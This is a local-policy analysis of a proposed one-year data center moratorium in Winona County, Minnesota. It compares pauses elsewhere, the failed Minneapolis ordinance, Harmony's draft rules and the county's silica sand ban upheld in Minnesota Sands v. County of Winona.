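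A county may not need a full year. Sioux County, Iowa, paused data centers in June 2026 and approved rules on water, electricity and noise by late October, while a company was considering a site there. Dan Altena, the only supervisor to vote against lifting the pause, wanted more time to work on the rules and hold informational meetings, according to KSCJ's *Sioux County officials lift moratorium, approve data center regulations* (2026).

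Winona County could repeal its pause early if it worked as fast as Sioux County, so a short study is not a reason to reject a one-year limit. The pause would also help with a problem that Houston County's choice leaves unsolved. A county has to publish its proposed rules before adopting them, which gives a developer who thinks the draft is too strict a reason to apply quickly under the old rules. During a pause, the county can publish a draft, hear objections and revise it without prompting a rush of applications.

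All of this depends on the county doing the work. Rayhons offered his roadmap as an alternative to a pause, but it would be just as useful as part of one. When the Winona County board adopts the ordinance, it could name the people responsible for the research and set a date for a first draft. It could begin the conditional use amendment at the same time. Then, if the study stalled and the pause expired, a data center would still need the board's permission.

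### What the pause would cost

No one has applied to build a data center in Winona County, so a pause would not stop any construction or break any agreement. Iowa Public Radio reports that Matthew Ung, a supervisor in Woodbury County, Iowa, asked people to see his county's pause as an "olive branch".

Opponents of a pause worry that it could keep companies away. At the same meeting, Dean Bradham, a member of a plumbers' and steamfitters' union, said data centers bring jobs, tax revenue and growth, and that Woodbury County was too quick to block them. Andy Buck, a supervisor in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, feared that his county could fall behind in a growing industry. Minneapolis approved a six-month pause 8-5 in May, after opponents warned that it could discourage investment downtown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026).

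Nobles County gives some idea of what a rural county could lose. Geronimo estimated that its project there would create at least 85 permanent jobs, start a $10 million charitable fund and raise property tax receipts across the county by $12.8 million a year, or 39%. These are a developer's estimates, and the county lost the project by refusing a zoning change, not by adopting a pause. But a county would lose the same benefits if a pause drove away a similar project for good.

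Building-trades leaders in Minnesota emphasize the construction work. Kyle O'Neill, of an electricians' union local in Minneapolis, told Martucci that more than 400 members were out of work and that one large data center would employ most of them. Kevin Pranis, of the Laborers' International Union of North America, says these projects also give apprentices somewhere to train. He said in Marketplace's *What's at stake in Minnesota's data center debate* that the union has to train fewer people if there is too little work.

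Their position is partly compatible with a county pause. Dan McConnell, president of the Minnesota Building and Construction Trades Council, opposes a proposed national pause because he thinks local communities should decide what makes sense for them and have the tools to prevent harm. A pause by the Winona County board would be a local decision, and an interim ordinance is one of the board's tools. Pranis suggested thicker walls to reduce noise and lights that point away from houses, both of which a county could require once it had written the rules. The unions on McConnell's council disagree with one another about data centers.

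Supporters argue that a proposal could come soon, but also that the pause would cost little because there isn't one yet. These claims are in some tension, but both can be true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company would propose a data center in Winona County during the year, and a 20% chance that the pause would make such a company leave for good. The chance of losing a project is then 2%. If the project were worth $12.8 million a year in property tax, the expected loss would be about $256,000 a year.

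The benefit of a pause also depends on whether a company proposes a data center. If *p* is the chance of a proposal, *b* the benefit of having better rules when it arrives, *c* the expected loss from delaying or losing it, and *s* the cost of the staff time, the pause is worthwhile when *p* × (*b* − *c*) is greater than *s*. If *b* is greater than *c*, a higher chance of a proposal strengthens the case for a pause and can be enough to justify the staff time. If *c* is greater than *b*, the pause is not worthwhile however likely a proposal is. The county would have to spend most of *s* on writing rules even without a pause.

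The harm from acting too late is harder to undo. A company may come back after a one-year delay, although some will not, but a completed data center will probably stay for decades. In Farmington, south of Saint Paul, Cathy and Gary Johnson spent more than two years fighting a data center planned across the street from their home and dropped their lawsuit when they ran out of money. Their neighbor Terrie Pearson told Marketplace that a realtor had valued her house at about $500,000, but at $100,000 less once digging began.

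A pause can also give residents a false sense of security. Before Wright County, Minnesota, held its May hearing, people on social media mistook the proposed pause for a way to delay a data center in the city of Monticello, and the county had to correct them, according to Ingstad Media's *Wright County Officials Offer Clarification on Data Center Moratorium*. Winona County residents could similarly mistakenly believe that a county pause covers Lewiston or St. Charles.

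### Residents who want a permanent ban

Some residents want more than a pause. At the Woodbury County meeting, Maria Rundquist of Sioux City said she hoped officials would "not get any data centers in here". At public hearings in Manitowoc County, Wisconsin, residents have asked for a permanent ban. Tyler Martell, the county executive, replied that a county cannot ban a type of development and has to give businesses fair and consistent rules, according to NBC 26's *Manitowoc County proposes data center restrictions*.

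Many people who want a ban do not believe that better rules would help. State Senator Erin Maye Quade, who represents a district near Meta's data center in Rosemount and supports a statewide pause, told Martucci that a corporation's commitments mean nothing to her because it can back away from them. That risk is a good reason to write requirements into an ordinance or permit, which a county can enforce, instead of accepting a promise. It is a weaker reason for a ban, unless the county also doubts that it can enforce those requirements.

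Martell's answer might not apply in Minnesota, where courts upheld Winona County's ban on silica sand mining. But a data center ban would need supporting evidence, and the county has not collected any yet. Residents who want a ban therefore have a reason to support the pause and the study. They would have less reason if the board promised in advance to allow data centers somewhere.

### How common pauses have become

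At least 76 local governments in the United States had tried to pause or ban data centers by August 2026, and most had succeeded, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). The count comes from the National League of Cities, which found only three permanent bans. The true number of attempts is probably higher, since a separate count by Georgia Tech found almost 40 local governments that had approved pauses in Georgia alone.

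Eagan adopted Minnesota's first pause, which runs until 17 February 2027 unless the council ends it sooner, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota's first-ever ban on data center, crypto operations approved*. The city of Carver, southwest of Minneapolis, followed in April with no project pending, as FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers* reports. The table lists some of the pauses adopted since.

| Place | Date in 2026 | Length | Known new project under its zoning |
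|---|---|---|---|
| Eagan | 17 February | One year | None reported |
| Carver | 6 April | One year | None |
| Le Sueur County | 26 May | One year | None reported |
| Inver Grove Heights | 26 June | One year | Yes, about 5 megawatts |
| Caledonia | 26 October | One year | None reported |
| Brown County | 17 November | One year | None |

Elko New Market and Wright County also adopted pauses in May, and Nicollet and Big Stone counties did so during the year. Pine County's board voted for one in July.

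Winona County would therefore not be unusual in acting without an applicant. Among the places in the table, only Inver Grove Heights is known to have had a project waiting, and it is also the one that a developer sued. Pauses appeal to both suburbs and farming counties, and a city can disagree with its county, as Caledonia did when it adopted a pause about three months after Houston County declined one.

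Pauses elsewhere can be a practical reason to adopt one. If developers avoid neighboring counties that have pauses, they could propose a data center in Winona County instead. This argument is weaker because Houston County has left its own land open.

But the number of pauses is poor evidence that they work. Officials often copy one another, and most of those in the table acted before Eagan's one-year pause, the first, had ended. They may also be responding to the same public mood. Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026) describes data centers as a stand-in for broader anger about AI, and says this anger affects even small projects. A count of pauses also tends to miss places that considered one and chose something else. Lincoln County, South Dakota, for example, rejected a one-year pause on hyperscale data centers, and its commissioners voted 3-2 to have the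 planning department review existing rules instead, according to Sioux Falls Simplified's *Lincoln County shuts down data center moratorium*.

### The premise that matters most

The disagreement is mainly about whether a year of study would produce better rules than the county could write without a pause. Rayhons opposed a pause but agreed that his county needed safeguards, and he was willing to make data centers a conditional use right away. The building-trades leaders want local governments to be able to prevent harm. Both positions are compatible with believing that Winona County's current zoning is inadequate and that a developer may eventually come.

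A year's delay is worthwhile if it produces standards that could govern a data center for decades, but not if the county ends the year with the zoning it has now. The case for a pause is stronger if the Winona County board commits to a work plan when it adopts one. Without that commitment, "timestamp," Zehnder's word for the pause, would be fair, and the conditional use amendment would protect residents better.

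## What has followed such pauses elsewhere and in Winona County's own past

A pause on development can end in four ways:

- The government adopts permanent rules. Sioux County, Iowa, did this about four months after it paused data centers in June 2026.
- It adopts a permanent ban, as Marshall County, Indiana, has done, according to IPM's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers*.
- It extends the pause. Oakland, California, voted in November 2026 to keep its own in place until October 2027, Daily Caller News Foundation's *Minneapolis Narrowly Votes To Make Big Data Centers Buy Green Power* reports.
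- The pause expires and the old rules remain. This happened in Minneapolis on 21 November 2026.

Goodhue County, up the Mississippi from Winona County, paused silica sand mining in September 2011, extended the pause for a year in August 2012, and approved limited mining in June 2013, according to MPR News' *Limited frac sand mining approved in Goodhue County* (2013). The county used most of the two years that state law allows for such a pause.

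Failed pauses are harder to find than successful ones because a pause can expire without a vote. A six-month pause in DeKalb County, Indiana, ran out in October 2026, but IPM does not report whether the county had adopted rules by then. Oneida County's livestock pause is also an uncertain example, because WXPR's only source for saying that no ordinance followed is a commenter at a hearing.

### How the Minneapolis pause ended without rules

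The Minneapolis City Council voted for a six-month pause in May 2026 and approved it again on 25 June (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis data center development pause approved by city council*). The pause never applied to downtown projects smaller than 350,000 square feet.

On 12 November, nine days before the pause expired, the council rejected a full ban 6-7. It then passed a set of limits 7-6, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council approves regulations for data centers*. One member, Jamison Whiting, voted against the ban and for the limits. McLaughlin, in *Limits on size, location of data centers in Minneapolis narrowly approved*, and other reporters described the main terms:

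- A new data center could go only in an existing downtown building, and could not be the building's main use.
- Its computer space could cover 50,000 square feet, or up to 150,000 if the operator paid for renewable power.
- The equipment had to be above the second floor and at least 20 feet from exterior walls, or 100 feet where homes were next door.
- The developer had to disclose expected water, electricity and generator use, and plan for noise and for closing the site.

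The new ordinance's limits would have prohibited a downtown project of 200,000 square feet, which the pause had exempted.

Most of the argument was about a late amendment that required council approval for every new data center. It used overlay districts, which add a second layer of zoning to particular land. Council member Aurin Chowdhury wanted "an up or down vote that evolves with the industry" and said it would let members consider a data center's purpose, such as AI surveillance, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026). Elizabeth Shaffer, who had helped write the limits, replied that every proposal might become a "political fight" and voted against the final version.

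Adam Duininck, head of the Minneapolis Downtown Council, a business group, called the amendment a "total non-starter" because it would make developers plan for more time and risk. He said an office building with an AI data center inside had just sold for $235 million, about eight times its earlier assessed value, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Downtown Council CEO calls for veto of data center ordinance*.

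Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance on 19 November. He objected to the case-by-case votes and to limiting data centers to existing buildings in two downtown districts, and said the result would be a "de facto ban", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis mayor vetoes council’s data center ordinance* (2026). He offered to sign the version city staff first proposed. The council's 7-5 vote to override him the next day fell two votes short of the nine needed, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council fails to overturn mayor vetoes on police chief nomination*.

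*Minneapolis Data Center Moratorium Ends After Veto Override Fails* (McBride, 2026) reports that the pause then ended with no new rules. The city's planning commission will hold a hearing on another version on 14 December, and the council plans a final vote on 17 December, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis will try again to pass data center regulations next month* (2026). The gap may therefore last only a few weeks, but a developer can apply during that time, which the pause was meant to prevent.

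The Minneapolis effort failed even though the city had finished its study and drafted detailed standards. The council and mayor disagreed about how much discretion elected officials should keep, and they did not address that disagreement until the last ten days. Winona County has no mayor to veto its board's ordinances, but its commissioners could split over the same question. Commissioners who want to be able to refuse a data center that meets the county's standards would need something closer to the Minneapolis amendment than a conditional use permit. The board could settle this question early in the year and schedule its final vote several months before the pause expires.

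### Harmony's rules, written without a pause

Harmony, in neighboring Fillmore County, has been trying to write data center rules without pausing development. The electric cooperative MiEnergy approached the city in fall 2025 about a possible data center, according to City of Harmony's *Joint Planning Session* (2026), the minutes of an August meeting. Like Winona County, Harmony had no ordinances that specifically addressed data centers, but it already had a possible site.

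The table gives the main terms of the fourth draft from the City of Harmony. The council considered a sixth draft in November, so some details may have changed.

| Subject | What the fourth draft requires |
|---|---|
| Approval | Rezoning to a new industrial technology district, then a conditional use permit |
| Distance | 300 feet from the site's own boundaries, and 500 feet from residential, commercial or agricultural land |
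| Noise | Compliance with state limits, a study before construction, a test within six months of opening, and a study every year |
| Cooling | A closed-loop or air-based system, with no evaporative cooling |
| Other water use | No more than 60,000 gallons a month without city approval |
| Electricity | No more than 55 megawatts |
| Generator tests | Weekdays from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., up to 100 hours a year for each generator |

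The draft defines a data center as a facility used "primarily" to store, manage, process and transmit digital data. Like Oneida County's definition, this is a purpose test, but it omits the wording that could cover a single server room. The draft also requires a permit for any expansion that adds floor space or electrical demand. Winona County could borrow most of this wording.

The application requirements are also worth copying. A developer must describe the whole project, including later phases, so that the city does not approve a small building and then get requests for a much larger one. The utilities must confirm in writing that there is enough power, water and sewer capacity. The developer pays for every study, including a noise study that must measure low-pitched sound separately.

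Some of the numbers would work badly if the county copied them. With farmland on every side, a 500-foot setback would leave no room to build on a square site smaller than about 23 acres. A one-story building of 100,000 square feet would need about 40 acres, so the draft's separate five-acre minimum for buildings above that size would almost never matter. Winona County would need to measure its industrial zone in New Hartford Township before choosing a setback, because a large one might unintentionally rule out data centers there.

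The generator rule also has a gap, which a limit on total testing hours would close. A 55-megawatt data center might have 20 backup generators. If the operator tested them one at a time for 100 hours each, neighbors would hear a generator for 2,000 of the roughly 2,080 hours a year when the draft permits testing.

Harmony based its limits on electricity and water on local conditions. Soren Mattick, the city's contracted attorney, said the 55-megawatt limit came from the capacity the utility believed was available at the proposed site. The city based the water limit on other heavy users in town, and officials questioned whether it was right. The electricity limit could also draw a lawsuit like the one over Eagan's power limit.

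Mattick told officials that they could add conditions to a permit if the conditions were reasonably related to the project's effects. Loosening a written standard would generally require an amendment, which is a reason to start with moderate standards and tighten them for a difficult site. He was more cautious about the draft's "community benefit agreement", which could require a developer to pay for things such as parks and emergency equipment, and said cities should first consider how far their authority extends.

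Harmony residents cared less about how the ordinance was drafted than about whether the city should want a data center at all. The city received 42 written submissions in August (Hanson, 2026, *Harmony Data Center Ordinance Changes*). About 20 people spoke at the planning commission's hearing on 28 October. One played a recording of a generator but did not know how far away the microphone had been. Ann Lyons, who runs a Facebook group about the proposal, said people had first heard that it would be four shipping containers. Betsy Young asked the city to adopt a pause, as other small cities had. Stuart Morem, who heads the city's economic development authority, called the ordinance a "critical step" because data centers could otherwise arrive without regulations. The commission recommended the ordinance (Hanson, 2026, *Harmony Data Center Ordinance Recommended by P & Z*).

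On 10 November the Harmony city council voted down a motion to approve the sixth draft of its data center ordinance. Mayor Steve Donney voted for the motion and Tara Morem abstained. A resident had warned that the state might soon tighten its noise limits and that a data center approved before then could keep the old ones, so the council decided to amend the noise section before voting again. Wingert (2026), in *Harmony Council to Amend Proposed Data Center Ordinance*, also reports that a council member asked whether the city could stop a data center without the ordinance. City attorney Greg Schieber said the city could refuse one under the current zoning, but that someone could challenge the refusal.

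Harmony's experience shows that a small government can write detailed rules without a pause, but the process is slow. A year after MiEnergy approached the city, Harmony had written six drafts but had not adopted a new ordinance, and a developer could have applied under the old one throughout that time. Winona County could save several months by starting from Harmony's draft, but a one-year limit does not look excessive.

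### What the Indiana count can show

In October 2026, researchers at Indiana University's Environmental Resilience Institute counted 32 Indiana counties with pauses, 14 with ordinances that regulate data centers, and four places that do not permit them. The total of about 50, in a state with 92 counties, was up from about 30 in July. Therese Dorau, an assistant director at the institute, told IPM that several pauses had led to permanent decisions, some of them bans and others new zoning rules. On 19 October, Starke County approved a ban.

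Of the places that had reached a lasting decision, more than three times as many chose regulation as chose a ban. This is some evidence against the fear that a pause is simply the first step toward a ban.

The count cannot show how likely a pause is to produce good rules. It records what each place had in force in October, and a county with a regulatory ordinance may never have had a pause. It also does not distinguish strict ordinances from weak ones. Many of the pauses were too new to judge. Steuben County adopted a six-month pause in September, and Marion County's, which created a committee to propose zoning rules, lasts until the end of 2027. A better test would follow every county that paused in, say, the first half of 2026 and record what it had in force two years later.

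### Winona County's pause on silica sand mining

Winona County's own experience is more useful than the Indiana count because it covers the years after one pause. In September 2011 the county received three applications to mine silica sand, a hard, nearly pure quartz sand that oil and gas companies pump underground in hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. Demand for the sand had risen sharply.

In January 2012 the county board denied all three applications and told the companies they could reapply later. It then voted 3-2 for a three-month pause so staff could study truck traffic, land use and other concerns, according to MPR News' *Winona Co. imposes moratorium on frack sand mining* (2012). Because the board denied the applications first, none of them were left pending during the study.

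Jason Gilman, then the county's planning director, said the new sand mines differed from the county's familiar quarries in intensity, scope and size, a reason for the pause that also applies to data centers. MPR News' *Silica sand mining moratorium in Winona County expires* (2012) reports that in three months the county prepared an application packet, wrote criteria for environmental studies and approved an agreement that made mining companies pay for road damage. Winona County's pause was the shortest of the nine local pauses on sand mining in southeastern Minnesota. In March 2012, the City of Winona adopted its own one-year pause, which also covered washing, storing and processing sand.

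The county adopted additional rules and then let its pause expire in May 2012, so the pause succeeded in producing rules on time. Only one of the three original applicants reapplied, and it received a permit in June 2013.

The pause also did not deter every investor. Minnesota Sands, a mining company, acquired four leases in the county during the pause and applied for permits at two sites that August. But the company had risked little, since each lease cost $1,000 at signing. A data center developer choosing where to spend hundreds of millions of dollars might be more cautious.

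The rules left open whether the county wanted large sand mines. The county told Minnesota Sands that the company needed a full environmental impact statement before it could apply. The market for fracking sand crashed during the review, according to the company's president, and the company gave up on both permits. In 2013 the state began requiring environmental review for every silica sand project.

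### The 2016 ban and the lawsuit

In 2016 the Land Stewardship Project asked the county board to ban fracking sand operations. The group had argued in a published legal analysis that a ban carried less legal risk than judging mines case by case through permits. The board sent the proposal to its planning commission and the county attorney, held hearings and received hundreds of comments. It chose a version the county attorney recommended and passed it on 22 November, after what the group called a 17-month campaign (*In Historic Vote, Winona County Board Passes Ban on Frac Sand Operations*, 2016).

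The ordinance prohibits new mining and processing of "industrial minerals", which include silica sand. A landowner with a conditional use permit can still dig "construction minerals", such as gravel and ordinary sand for local building.

The board adopted the ban more than four years after the pause ended and through a separate process, so the sand dispute is not evidence that a pause leads to prohibition. Still, it shows that permanent rules may last only until the public and the board change their minds.

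Minnesota Sands sued in March 2017 and lost in three courts. The Minnesota Supreme Court split 4-3, according to an Associated Press report in SEJ's digest for environmental journalists, *Supreme Court Upholds Winona County's Silica Sand Mining Ban* (2020). Justice Chutich wrote the majority opinion in *Minnesota Sands, LLC vs. County of Winona, Minnesota* (2020).

The company's first claim concerned interstate commerce. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and courts infer from this that states and counties may not discriminate against that trade. Judges look for discrimination first in a law's wording, then in its purpose or practical effect, and a law that discriminates in any of these ways almost always fails. A law that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

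Minnesota Sands argued that the ordinance was really an export ban. Minnesota has no significant oil or gas reserves, so all its customers for fracking sand were in other states, while the county still permitted sand mining for "local" construction. The majority gave several answers:

- The ban applied to every landowner and every buyer. Minnesota companies that make glass, countertops and shingles lost access to the county's silica sand too.
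- "Local" did not mean "in-state", because it could include the part of Wisconsin across the river.
- Removing the word "local" would not have helped the company, which had no interest in selling sand for construction anywhere.
- Some residents had attacked the fracking industry at the hearings, but the board had not relied on those comments in its findings.

The company's second claim was that the county had taken its property without paying for it. The majority noted that the leases let the company use the land only for mining, and that the farmers could keep growing crops until mining began. Mining required an environmental review and a conditional use permit, which the county might have refused. The company owed the farmers another $9,000 under each lease only if it got the permit. The majority concluded that the company's rights were "inchoate", meaning not yet fully in existence, so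 the county had no property to take.

One Court of Appeals judge objected in 2018 that this reasoning was circular, since Minnesota Sands could not get a permit because of the ban it was challenging. *Ordinance Banning Industrial Mineral Mining Not a Regulatory Taking* (2018), on a property-law blog, quotes his opinion at length. The objection would be stronger if the ban had interrupted an active application, but the company had abandoned its applications years earlier and took no further steps toward mining for nearly four years.

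### How far the sand ruling carries over to data centers

The interstate-commerce reasoning applies well to data centers. A ban or pause would affect a Minnesota company that needed computing as much as one from California, even if most of a data center's users lived elsewhere. But the county would have to avoid favoring local customers. An exemption for a clinic's server room would be based on the room's use, while one for data centers that serve "local businesses" would invite the argument that Minnesota Sands made about construction sand, which Justice Anderson accepted in his dissent.

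The board would also need to choose its reasons for a ban carefully. The county won the Minnesota Sands case partly because the board's findings did not rely on hostility to fracking. If commissioners justified a data center ban by saying that AI is harmful, a developer would have evidence that Minnesota Sands lacked. Findings about groundwater, noise and farmland would be much safer.

The property ruling is a less certain guide. A developer with only an option to buy land, conditional on zoning approval, would be in about the same position as Minnesota Sands. But every mine in the county needed a discretionary permit even before the ban. If a data center is already a permitted use in the general industry district, a company that owned land there would have a right to build one without the board's discretionary approval. It would still have trouble proving a taking, because it could use the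 land for a warehouse or factory instead. The majority said that if the landowners themselves had sued over the sand ban, the case would have been "relatively easy to decide" because their land had other uses. If the county adopted a conditional use requirement before any company bought land, data centers would be in a position closer to that of the sand mines.

The decision also left open several arguments that a data center company could raise. Minnesota Sands did not argue on appeal that the ban's burden on trade was excessive compared with its benefits, so the justices did not weigh the two. It had also dropped its claims that the ban denied it equal protection and due process and broke a state rule that zoning must apply uniformly.

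Evidence might matter most if the county had to defend its restrictions in court. Processing silica sand can take up to 6,000 gallons of water a minute, and the usual method returns the leftover water and chemicals, some of them hazardous, to the mine untreated. The majority in the county's silica sand case noted the danger this posed to groundwater in the local karst. A large data center with evaporative cooling and diesel tanks might raise related concerns, but a small air-cooled one would not. The county could therefore defend limits on size, cooling and fuel storage more easily than a ban on every data center.
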